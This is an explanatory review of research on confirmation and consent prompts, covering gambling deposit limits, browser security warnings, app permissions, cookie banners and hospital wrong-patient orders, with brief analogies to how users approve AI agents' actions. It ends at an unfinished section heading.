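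Evaluations of the Norwegian cap rely heavily on what players say about it. In *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths surveyed 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers. Four-fifths viewed the cap positively, and very few said they gambled elsewhere after reaching it. Higher-risk players were more likely to turn to other companies, and Heirene and Wohl put the share of them who reported doing so at 16–18%. The survey covered only current customers, so it may have missed some who had left altogether.

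A cap on each player also doesn't limit how many people play. Norsk Tipping's online casino grew from 200,000 customers in 2020 to 400,000 in 2025, according to SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026). Norway's gambling regulator worries that more young people will develop problems despite the loss limits.

Better evidence about spending comes from the Netherlands. Since October 2024, players there have faced friction when choosing a high deposit limit, because they must contact the operator to set one above €350 a month (€150 if they are under 24). The regulator also expects a hard stop, with operators blocking further deposits once a player's net deposits pass €700 in a month (€300 for young adults), unless the player can afford more.

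The Kansspelautoriteit's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026), an evaluation by that regulator, compares the months before and after the change:

| | Before October 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| New players choosing a limit above €350 (€150 if under 24) | Vast majority | Under 50% |
| Players over the net deposit threshold | 9.7% | 3.8% in October 2024, 2.2% in March 2025 |
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
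| Accounts losing more than €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Monthly searches for illegal gambling sites | 765,000 | 941,000 |

Large losses fell immediately, and more accounts began to lose around €300 or €700 a month, as one would expect if the thresholds were stopping people. The average loss per account overstates the change, because the number of active accounts kept growing. Operators' total revenue fell by less and was 16% lower in May 2025 than in September 2024. Because the two rules started together, the figures don't separate the effect of the extra step from that of the block.

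Players probably moved some of their losses to other accounts or illegal sites. The evaluation counts accounts rather than people, and the average Dutch player has about 2.4 of them, so someone blocked by one operator could deposit with another. Searches for illegal sites rose by 23%. About 93% of players still visited only legal sites in a given month, but that figure is a poor guide to where the money went, because a few heavy gamblers account for much of it. Before the change, accounts losing more than €1,000 a month generated 74% of operators' revenue. The Kansspelautoriteit could not yet estimate how much money had gone to illegal sites.

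Countries differ on whether a deposit limit applies across gambling sites. Germany limits sports-betting deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed operators, whereas Belgium's limit of €200 a week applies to each website separately, according to *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. A shared limit prevents the easiest workaround, which is to deposit on another licensed site, but it doesn't cover unlicensed sites.

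### Britain's new rules

Britain has kept financial limits voluntary, but since 31 October 2025 operators have had to prompt new customers to set one before their first deposit. Setting a limit must be the default choice, and customers who decline must confirm that they don't want one. At least every six months, customers with limits get a reminder to review their account, while those without get a yearly prompt to consider setting one.

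The rules follow BIT's advice on empty boxes but not on default amounts. *Changes to customer-led tools* (Williams, 2025) explains that operators cannot even put a grayed-out suggestion in the box, because it might steer customers towards a limit that is wrong for them. This rules out low suggestions such as £50 as well as high ones such as £10,000.

Since 30 September 2026, every operator has also had to offer gross deposit limits, and only those may be called "deposit limits". The Commission had planned this change for June but gave operators more time, according to the Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026). People find the limits themselves confusing, though consistent names may help. In the Gambling Commission's *Exploring consumer journeys using deposit limits* (2025), participants had to work out how much more a woman with a £200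 monthly limit could deposit after depositing £100 and later withdrawing £50. Only 46% of those asked about a gross limit gave the correct answer, £100, and 43% got the equivalent question about a net limit right.

It is too early to know whether the new rules reduce losses. The National Centre for Social Research is evaluating several of Britain's gambling reforms and expects to report by the end of 2026. In *Evaluation update*, Sutcliffe (2026) lists stake limits for online slots, financial vulnerability checks and direct marketing among the policies being evaluated, but does not mention deposit limits.

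## Browser security warnings

Browser warnings, unlike gambling tools, are for people who don't realize the web page they requested may be dangerous. The browser stops loading the page and asks whether to continue, so the warning is a reconfirmation prompt. Browser makers can log how millions of people respond and randomly assign users to different warning designs.

### What the warnings ask

Browsers show malware warnings for sites that try to infect the user's computer, and phishing warnings for sites that imitate a trusted one to steal passwords. In 2013 Firefox and Chrome both identified these sites from a list that Google maintains. The list produced so few false alarms that Akhawe and Felt (2013) treated them as negligible in *Alice in Warningland*. Leaving the site was therefore nearly always the right response to a warning.

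A certificate warning is harder to judge. A site that encrypts its traffic presents a certificate, a digital document in which an authority trusted by the browser vouches for the site's identity. If the certificate fails the browser's checks, somebody on the network may be posing as the site to read what the user sends. But the checks also fail when the owner of an honest site lets a certificate expire, issues their own instead of getting one from a recognized authority, or uses one on an address it doesn't cover. The browser usually can't distinguish these errors from an attack, so it leaves the decision to the user, who generally has even less information.

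Most certificate warnings were probably false alarms, because careless site owners are far more common than attackers. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier finding that 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered false warnings because they were misconfigured. They could not count the false alarms in their own data.

Researchers usually report a click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that users dismiss to reach the page and is equivalent to an approval rate. This rate is more informative than usual for malware and phishing warnings because nearly all of them are genuine, so the share of warnings that users heed is close to the catch rate. For certificate warnings, the rate combines people who ignored a real attack with people who correctly ignored a false alarm.

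### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that don't

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You’ve Been Warned*, staged a phishing attack on 60 people who thought they were taking part in a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent an email that appeared to come from the shop and linked to a copy of its login page. What happened next depended on the participant's browser:

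| Warning | People | Followed a phishing link | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, not interrupting | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The interrupting warnings blocked the page until the person chose what to do. The milder Internet Explorer warning was a small box that offered no choices, could take up to five seconds to appear, and vanished if the person was typing. Six of the ten people given the milder warning missed it at least once, and the ten as a group gave away their details as often as people who saw no warning.

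The gap between the two interrupting warnings is harder to explain, since participants used the browser they already had and the groups were small. Familiarity probably played a part. Internet Explorer used a similar page for certificate errors, and half of the people who saw its phishing warning thought they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. People who recognized a warning were more likely to ignore it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. Cranor warned designers about this effect.

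Warnings protected some people who did not fully read or understand them. All 20 Firefox users turned back, though only 13 read the whole warning. Two Internet Explorer users stayed safe by accident, closing the warning and clicking the link again four or five times because they thought the site was broken. About a third of those who turned back believed that leaving would cancel their order.

### How users responded to 25 million warnings

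Laboratory studies had made certificate warnings look nearly useless. In a 2009 study, between 55% and 100% of participants clicked through them, depending on the browser and the site. But when other researchers repeated that study, more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they either felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by using statistics that Firefox and Chrome users had agreed to share, collecting responses to 25.4 million warnings, mostly in May and June 2013.

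| Warning | Firefox: click-through rate | Firefox: clicks needed to proceed | Chrome: click-through rate | Chrome: clicks needed to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 1 | 23.2% | 2 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 1 | 18.0% | 2 |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 3 | 70.2% | 1 |

By these figures, malware and phishing warnings stopped users about 91% to 93% of the time in Firefox and 77% to 82% of the time in Chrome. This is strong evidence that people do not always click past security prompts. The warnings were rare and nearly always right, and users who left usually gave up no more than one web page.

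The share of malware warnings that Chrome users clicked through varied from 11.2% to 24.9% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt suspect the rate varied because Chrome showed a full warning even when a reputable site loaded a single item, such as an advertisement, from an address on the malware list. Users who trusted the site may not have believed the warning. Firefox blocked the suspicious item without asking users, who had little basis for deciding whether it was safe.

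The data have some weaknesses. The users had volunteered to share their statistics, and the Firefox certificate figure comes from only 10,976 warnings, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome. Those Firefox warnings were all from pre-release versions. Technical skill did not seem to make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing.

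Chrome users decided quickly. Of those who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds. Neither is long enough to study a paragraph of technical text. Users were also quickest to dismiss the errors they saw most often:

| Certificate error in Chrome | Share of warnings | Click-through rate | About half of responses came within |
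|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name does not match | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. Habituation would produce such a pattern, but they acknowledge that surprise would too. An expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the day before, whereas a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit. The study did not follow individuals over time, so it can't distinguish habituation from surprise.

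Some users were clearly paying attention. In 21.3% of cases where Firefox users reached the last step before proceeding, they unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent. But users rarely looked for more information, clicking Chrome's "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings and never opening Firefox's "Technical Details". A fact that should affect the decision therefore has to be in the main text of the prompt.

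### Extra clicks and remembered exceptions

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users, who had to click three times rather than once. Chrome users also clicked through malware and phishing warnings more often, even though Chrome required more clicks than Firefox for those, so the number of clicks may not explain the difference for certificate warnings. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely change their minds.

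Firefox also stored an exception by default once a user had accepted a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone comes across two sites with faulty certificates, leaves one immediately and visits the other nine times. In Firefox they see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome they see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90%, although they visited the same pages.

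Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people returned to such sites, so this explanation remains untested. If it is right, Chrome's failure to remember approvals may have added false alarms and made users less attentive to the remaining warnings. The example also shows why approval rates are hard to compare between AI agents. An agent that remembers approvals no longer asks about actions its user routinely accepts, so its approval rate can be lower even if the user is no more careful.

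Hard stops, which are warnings that users cannot click past, also distort the comparison. Chrome used them for certificate errors on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. They made up about 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's, and Akhawe and Felt left them out of the click-through rates. If users would have heeded all of these warnings even with the option to click past them, leaving them out could account for up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers.

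Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues then ran a randomized experiment to test how much of the 37-point gap came from design. In August 2013, as described in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, they showed some Chrome users a copy of the Firefox certificate warning. The click-through rate was 56.1% for the copy and 67.9% for Chrome's own warning, a difference of about 12 points. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation box, where about 15% of users had turned back in the earlier data. Adding that effect brings the difference to about 20 points, so design explains between a third and a half of the gap.

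The copied warning took two clicks to dismiss, and 98% of the people who made the first click also made the second. This suggests that a trivial extra click achieves little, although the figure leaves out anyone put off before the first click. Firefox's final box showed technical details of the error and may have stopped more people because it gave them something new to consider. The experiment also added pictures to Chrome's own warning, on the theory that people behave better when they feel watched. A picture of a policeman made no useful difference, and one of a criminal lowered the click-through rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

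### A redesign that people obeyed without understanding

Google then rewrote the warning with two aims, which Felt, Ainslie and colleagues measured separately in *Improving SSL Warnings*. The team mainly wanted users to understand the threat well enough to decide for themselves (comprehension). Failing that, they wanted users to turn back, whether or not they understood why (adherence).

The old warning was headed "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and discussed servers and security credentials. The new one was headed "Your connection is not private" and explained in one sentence that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. The change lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh.

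The new warning text barely improved comprehension. In surveys that drew 7,537 responses, Felt and colleagues showed people the text of a warning and asked one question about it. One question was whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or give the computer malware. The correct answer, a hacker reading the email, was chosen by 49.2% of people who saw the new text and 37.7% of those who saw the old text, while guessing would have scored 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the warning appeared on a bank's website. With each text, only 18% picked bank statements, and most people thought everything on the list was at risk.

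The one encouraging result was that people thought an attack was more likely on a banking site than on a site for watching films. This is sensible, because banks seldom misconfigure their certificates. It held for every warning text tested, including those of three other browsers. The wording made no measurable difference, so people may have held this view before they read the warning.

Changing the layout of Chrome's security warning made many more people turn back, while rewriting its text made little difference. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced". In a month-long experiment in 2014, Felt and colleagues randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to four warnings. People turned back at 30.9% of the old warnings and 32.1% of those that combined the new text with the old layout. When the warning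 had both the new text and the new layout, they turned back 58.3% of the time with a gray background and 53.3% with a yellow one.

The effect lasted after Google released the gray version to everyone in August 2014. In a sample of 26.5 million warnings, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. An effect due only to novelty would probably have worn off by then. But most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to the new design.

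Higher adherence does not mean better judgment. Felt and colleagues did not know which warnings were due to real attacks, so it is unknown how much the catch rate rose. If most of the warnings were false alarms, most of the additional refusals were of harmless pages. This may be acceptable when refusing means missing one web page, but an AI agent's user who refuses a harmless command delays their own work. Some people may also have turned back only because they couldn't find the link to proceed, though Felt and colleagues monitored Chrome's help center for such complaints and found none.

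### Repetition and warnings that change their appearance

People may stop looking at a warning that is always the same, so designers can try a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown, for example by turning red, adding a symbol or jiggling. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015) that activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply the second time someone saw a warning and kept falling after that. In experiments with brain scans and mouse tracking, people habituated more slowly to a polymorphic warning than to conventional ones.

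Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), tested whether attention to warnings recovers overnight and whether people get used to changes in a warning's appearance. A single session can't show either, so they scanned 15 people's brains and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day, the participants saw 40 warnings four times each and rated how serious they were. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied in appearance.

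The eye tracker counted how often a person's gaze came to rest on different parts of an image. The daily average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth, and attention recovered only partly overnight. In the paper's regressions, attention to the changing warnings fell about 35% more slowly within a day than attention to the fixed ones, and about 21% more slowly over the week. Changing the appearance therefore slowed habituation but did not stop it. However, participants saw 160 security warnings during half an hour in a scanner, far more than people see in ordinary use. The eye tracker also measured only whether people looked at the warnings, not whether they would obey them.

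The same paper describes a field experiment that measured behavior, using app-permission warnings instead of browser warnings. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students visited an Android app store and chose three unfamiliar apps to install and rank. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had tested them to make sure they knew the list. The students saw about five warnings a day, and 37% of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

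The researchers had planted the dangerous requests, so the results show what share of them students actually caught. Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start but only 55% after three weeks. Another group saw 16 designs, some of them animated, and the store switched to a different set of four every four days. That group's rate fell from 87% to 76%.

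The fall to 55% is discouraging for anyone relying on repeated approval. Low prevalence cannot explain it, because the dangerous requests were not rare. The students also understood the rules. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern at an average of 6 out of 7 for the forbidden permissions and 2 for the harmless ones.

Students may also have learned that the warnings didn't matter, because nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues point out that this was equally true of both groups, so it can't explain why the changing warnings did better. It could still explain some of the decline in each group. The analysis covers only the forbidden apps, so it gives no false refusal rate. Students were somewhat more likely to reject a forbidden app after a break of a day or more, but the evidence for this is weaker.

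Another approach is to make people engage with the key text before they can proceed, which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested in online experiments published in 2013 and 2014. Felt and colleagues report that small hurdles in software installation dialogs improved people's decisions, and suggest that the extra steps work partly by keeping people on the page longer.

The same experiments showed how quickly people stop reading. After participants had answered a dialog repeatedly in quick succession, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues changed the message inside it, and only 14% noticed immediately. Vance and colleagues recount that in the later experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed the change to about a third. Both experiments took place in single sessions, so they can't show whether forcing attention still works after a week. The longest test so far of changing a warning's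 appearance is the three-week one in the app store.

### Asking less often: Chrome's warnings for unencrypted sites

The browsers and phones in those studies have since changed. Google's newest browser warning is an example of how its designers now deal with repeated warnings. It warns about sites that use HTTP, the older, unencrypted way to load web pages, instead of HTTPS, which encrypts them and relies on certificates. An attacker on the network can read or alter an HTTP page, or send the user to a different site.

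For years Chrome merely displayed a passive "Not Secure" message in the address bar after the page had loaded. Many users never had a chance to see it because some sites use HTTP only briefly before redirecting to HTTPS. In 2022 Google added an optional setting that makes Chrome ask users before making an unencrypted connection. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that Google would turn it on for everyone. More than a billion users of Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing were due to get it in April 2026. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) reported in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that it was on by default for all users by October.

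A few years earlier, the same question would have appeared constantly. In 2015 only 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, but by about 2020 the share had reached 95% to 99%, where it leveled off. Even so, warning about every remaining HTTP page would have interrupted people regularly, so Google took several steps to reduce the number:

- Chrome tries HTTPS first and asks only if the site doesn't support it.
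- It asks only about sites that are new to the user or that they haven't visited recently. As long as someone keeps returning to a site they have approved, Chrome doesn't ask again.
- It ignores private addresses, such as a home router's settings page or a company's internal site. Their owners have trouble getting certificates, and only an attacker on the same local network could exploit the connection.
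- Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and asked them to switch.

Leaving out private addresses raises the share of visits that use HTTPS from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, which removes about four-fifths of the potential warnings. On Windows, it raises the share from 95% to 98%.

Google tested the warnings on a small percentage of users before the launch. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Thompson and colleagues expected these numbers to fall further as more sites switched. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that by the full launch, Google was telling users that most of them were unlikely to see the warnings at all.

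At this frequency, people should habituate much more slowly than in the app store, where students saw about five warnings a day. But because Chrome remembers approvals, it doesn't warn someone again if they approve a site at home and then open it on a hostile network, even though the risk has changed. A standing rule for an AI agent has the same weakness when an action that was safe in one folder is destructive in another.

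Showing people fewer warnings also does not guarantee better decisions. Thompson and colleagues report how many warnings people saw, but not how many they clicked through or whether the warnings prevented any attacks. Most HTTP sites are not under attack when someone visits them, so even a careful user will often be right to continue. Much of the benefit may come from site owners switching to HTTPS so that their visitors never see a warning.

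Google is applying the same pressure to certificates. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on an authority using a type of key called ECDSA P-256. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) explains that the change is part of preparing for attacks by quantum computers. A site that triggers the warning will usually be no more dangerous than it was the day before. Google has notified the affected authorities and urged site owners to replace their certificates before the deadline, so how many people see the warning will depend largely on how many owners act in time.

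## Consent dialogs for software, apps and cookies

A consent dialog asks someone to accept terms, data collection or access to their device before they continue. Its designers usually want people to accept, whereas browser makers gain nothing when people visit dangerous sites, so they design warnings to make people turn back. People also see consent dialogs far more often than security warnings, and the habits they learn from these dialogs may carry over to other prompts.

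### Dialogs that look like license agreements

Software installers often show an end-user license agreement, a long legal text with a button to accept it. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* points out that people have little reason to read one, because they can't use the software if they decline. It quotes a conference paper that found more than half of users spent less than eight seconds on a notice, too little time to read it.

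In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested whether people also respond this way to other dialogs. They showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varying features such as the politeness of the request and the button text. They used response times and visits to the online help to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. The more a version looked like a license agreement, the more likely people were to accept it without thinking.

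Social psychologists have found that people agree more often to polite requests, but in this study polite wording made people less likely to consent. So did button labels that presented the decision as voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell believe that politeness increased consent a little, but that habit had a stronger opposite effect. They think fewer people automatically accept a dialog that asks politely and offers a real choice, because it looks less like a license agreement.

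The result suggests that people learn to accept a type of dialog and then apply the habit to new ones that resemble it. People could therefore accept a permission prompt out of habit the first time they see it. However, response times and help visits are only indirect signs of thought. The experiment also included no harmful requests, so it can't show how often people would have missed one.

### App permissions: asking at installation

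Android phones originally asked for permissions when the user installed an app. After the user pressed "Download", a final page listed what the app could use, such as the camera or the contact list. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online about this page. They also interviewed 25 other users and watched them install apps on their own phones.

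In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The share was similar in the interviews, where four of 24 people looked at the list, ten had never noticed it, and ten knew it was there but didn't look. Three of that last group said they used to read it. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning, so habituation is a plausible reason they stopped. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, until so many did that she gradually stopped caring.

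Few people understood what they were accepting. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what different permissions allowed. The page's layout may have misled some of them, because Android listed the permission to make phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". About 32% of respondents thought this permission let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who knew it let the app place calls.

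A fifth of the 25 people interviewed could describe a specific occasion when an app's permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that this minority could protect others by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 read before installing an app. Users of AI agents rarely have reviews to rely on, because nobody else has reviewed the particular command on their screen.

The researchers did not plant any harmful apps, so they measured users' attention and understanding but not how often users caught a harmful app. Better understanding might not have been enough to stop harmful apps, since the students in the app-store experiment knew which permissions to reject and still let more forbidden apps through as the weeks passed.

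### App permissions: asking at first use

Installation is a poor time to ask, because the user hasn't used the app yet and may not know why it requests their data. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues studied the circumstances in which apps request data during ordinary use. They drew on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits what people expect in that situation. On a phone, this depends on what is happening at the time of the request, the app's role and the data requested.

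On this view, someone can reasonably allow an app's request in one situation and refuse the same request in another. A map app needs the phone's location while the phone's owner is following directions, but the owner may object if the app checks it again at night with the screen off. An answer given at installation has to cover both cases.

Researchers had proposed asking for 12 of the permissions while an app was running, so that people could tell from what they were doing why the app might need the data. Google adopted a similar approach in 2015 with Android 6.0, which asks for permission the first time an app needs a sensitive resource. Users could now refuse one permission and keep the app.

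But the phone then treated the first answer as a standing rule. If someone lets the map app see their location while driving, the phone may not ask again before the app checks it at night. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues pointed out that no deployed system yet considered the situation, the app's role and the type of data together. They suggested that phones grant clearly appropriate requests, deny clearly inappropriate ones, and ask only about the rest. Automated reviewers now check AI agents' actions in much the same way, although a phone would also have to predict what its owner would want.

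Felt and colleagues describe another proposal, "user-driven access control", which removes the prompt by building permission into something the user already does. For example, pressing a camera button shows that the user wants to take a photo, so the phone can give the app access to the camera without asking. This is harder to do with an AI agent, which takes many steps that its user never directly requested.

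### Cookie banners: position, highlighting and ticked boxes

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognize the visitor later or track them for advertising. European law requires consent for cookies that are not strictly necessary. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, this consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

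Few cookie banners gave people much choice at first. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, examined 1,000 banners from popular European sites in August 2018. Only 3.2% had buttons for both accepting and declining all cookies, while 68.0% had only an accept button and 27.8% offered no choice.

Utz and colleagues then showed different banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. When the banner was in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors interacted with it, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a bar along the top. They suggest that the corner banner covered more of the text people had come to read. Many people may therefore have clicked just to get it out of the way.

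On banners with only an "Accept" button, highlighting the button also raised the share of visitors who clicked from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile devices and from 21.1% to 26.9% on computers.

Some banners listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, each with its own box, and ticking these boxes in advance had a far larger effect. The table shows how many people accepted every category, among those who either accepted or declined them all. The second row comes from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to websites.

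| | Boxes left blank | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping website | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| About 2,000 websites using Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The Cookiebot figures cover about three million responses, but the websites chose their own settings, so their visitors may have differed in other ways. On the shopping website, Utz and colleagues assigned the designs to visitors in rotation, so that comparison is much stronger.

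### Why a consent rate measures the design too

If the people who responded to the two versions on the shopping website were alike, about 83% of them would have accepted or declined depending only on whether the boxes were already ticked. Neither the 83.55% acceptance rate with ticked boxes nor the 0.16% rate with blank ones shows what these people wanted, because the easiest answer in each version was to leave the boxes as they were.

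The consent rate also depends on which visitors the website counts. When the boxes were already ticked, about 1,150 people accepted every category. A company could report this as a consent rate of 84% if it counted only people who accepted or declined everything, or about 29% if it counted all of the roughly 4,000 visitors who saw the banner, most of whom ignored it.

People's own explanations also suggest that a click is weak evidence of a considered choice. In a survey that allowed several answers, 44 of the 61 participants who had clicked a banner said they did so because it annoyed them, 16 because they thought the site would not work otherwise, and 13 out of habit. Only 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. Very few visitors took the survey, so these numbers can't be applied to everyone.

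### How a click can serve as proof of consent

Under the GDPR, a website that relies on consent must be able to show that the visitor gave it. The software on the shopping website recorded the time, an identifier for the visitor, which banner they saw and which button they pressed. Such a record can prove that someone clicked "Accept", but not that they read or understood the banner.

The law requires consent to be informed, so in principle a click without understanding is not enough. Fassl, Gröber and Krombholz argue in *Stop the Consent Theater* (2021) that people's lack of understanding voids any claim of informed consent. But a regulator can inspect a website's banner and click log much more easily than it can find out what millions of visitors understood. A website with a clear enough banner and a complete log can therefore appear to have met its duty even if hardly anyone made an informed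 decision. A log of approved agent actions has the same weakness, because it shows who approved each action but not whether they examined it.

Refusing did not always stop the tracking either. Utz and colleagues cite a study of 2,000 popular websites, 92% of which set at least one cookie that could identify a visitor before showing any notice. Only 2.5% removed some cookies after the visitor opted out. When 94 people in the shopping-site survey described what they thought "Decline" did, 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted, which many websites do.

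### Do people refuse when refusing is easy?

People refuse more often when refusing is as easy as accepting, so these figures don't prove that they are indifferent to what they agree to. Hiding the "reject all" button behind another screen made people 17.1% less likely to reject cookies on websites they visited as part of a survey, and 9.4% less likely during their ordinary browsing. Purely visual tricks had weaker effects. Putting "accept all" first raised acceptance by 2% to 3.3%, and graying out the other options raised it by less than 2%.

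Some people will also make extra effort to refuse. On the shopping website, visitors who had to untick boxes declined about as often as those who had a "Decline" button, although unticking took five or six more clicks. Designers who hide the refusal option therefore override a real preference for at least some people.

Even when the shopping website gave "Accept" and "Decline" equal prominence, more visitors accepted than declined. Some may not have minded the cookies, while others may have expected to lose something by declining. Of the 94 people asked what "Decline" did, 28 thought it would keep them out of the website. Making refusal easy therefore also means telling people what will happen if they refuse. It is harder to make refusal easy with an AI agent, because refusing usually does hold up the user's work, even with well-arranged buttons.

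### The European Union's plan to limit repeated requests

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's cookie rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Visitors would be able to refuse cookies with a single click, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. After a refusal, the website would have to wait six months before asking again for the same purpose.

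The Commission also wanted to let people set their preferences once in the browser, which would send them to every website automatically. Websites would have to respect these signals, and large browser makers would have four years to provide them. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, had failed because websites did not have to obey it. According to Euronews (2026), critics warned that the plan could create new gatekeepers and make online advertising more expensive for European businesses.

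The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council kept the single-click refusal but shortened the wait before a site can ask again to four months and dropped the browser signals. A website could then ask someone who keeps refusing up to three times a year, rather than twice as under the Commission's plan. The privacy group noyb had criticized the Council's earlier move to drop the signals, predicting that Europeans would still have to click on banners billions of times a year.

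*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council also listed six purposes for which websites would not need consent, including security, anonymous visitor statistics and measuring the performance of ads that depend only on the page being viewed. This should remove some of the least important requests, leaving people with fewer banners to click through by habit. But the four-month wait would apply to each website separately, so people would still see banners on many of the new sites they visit, and a browser setting would have prevented most of those.

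None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Cornelißen reports that it expects to do so in February 2027. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Under the Council's version, member states would have 24 months after the law takes effect to write the cookie rules into national law, so some Europeans may not see any change until 2029 or later.

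## Hospital ordering systems that make clinicians confirm the patient

Hospital clinicians order drugs, tests and scans through a computer system, and if they have the wrong record open, the order goes to the wrong patient. Hospitals have tried to prevent this with confirmation prompts, and one randomized trial compared a single click with retyping the patient's details. The same systems also warn about dangerous drug combinations. Responding to those warnings requires medical judgment, while confirming the patient does not, because clinicians already know whom they mean to treat.

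### Counting wrong-patient orders

Voluntary reports by staff had suggested that the average hospital has nine wrong-patient orders a year, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) found far more by searching the ordering system's records. Its retract-and-reorder measure counts orders that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. For example, a doctor might order a scan for the patient in bed 4, realize that the patient in bed 5 needs it, cancel the order and enter it for the patient in bed 5.

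The researchers checked 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 such orders in 2009. Columbia University puts the rate at 58 per 100,000 orders, with one in six clinicians making the error at least once.

Most wrong-patient orders are slips, not errors of judgment. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that when researchers phoned clinicians soon after the errors, interruptions accounted for 80.6% of them and clicking on a neighboring name for only 10.6%. Green and Adelman (2016), in *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another*, explain that after an interruption, clinicians may forget that they had already switched patient records. They also cite a review of more than 1,500 wrong-patient orders,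 of which only 3.2% involved patients with similar-sounding names.

The measure misses any error that the clinician doesn't notice, including those that reach the patient. Spector and colleagues defend it by arguing that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and are up to 100 times as common. But even if the causes are the same, a prompt may not prevent both kinds of error equally well. Clinicians who would have noticed their error within ten minutes may also be the most likely to notice it when a prompt appears.

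### One click or retyping

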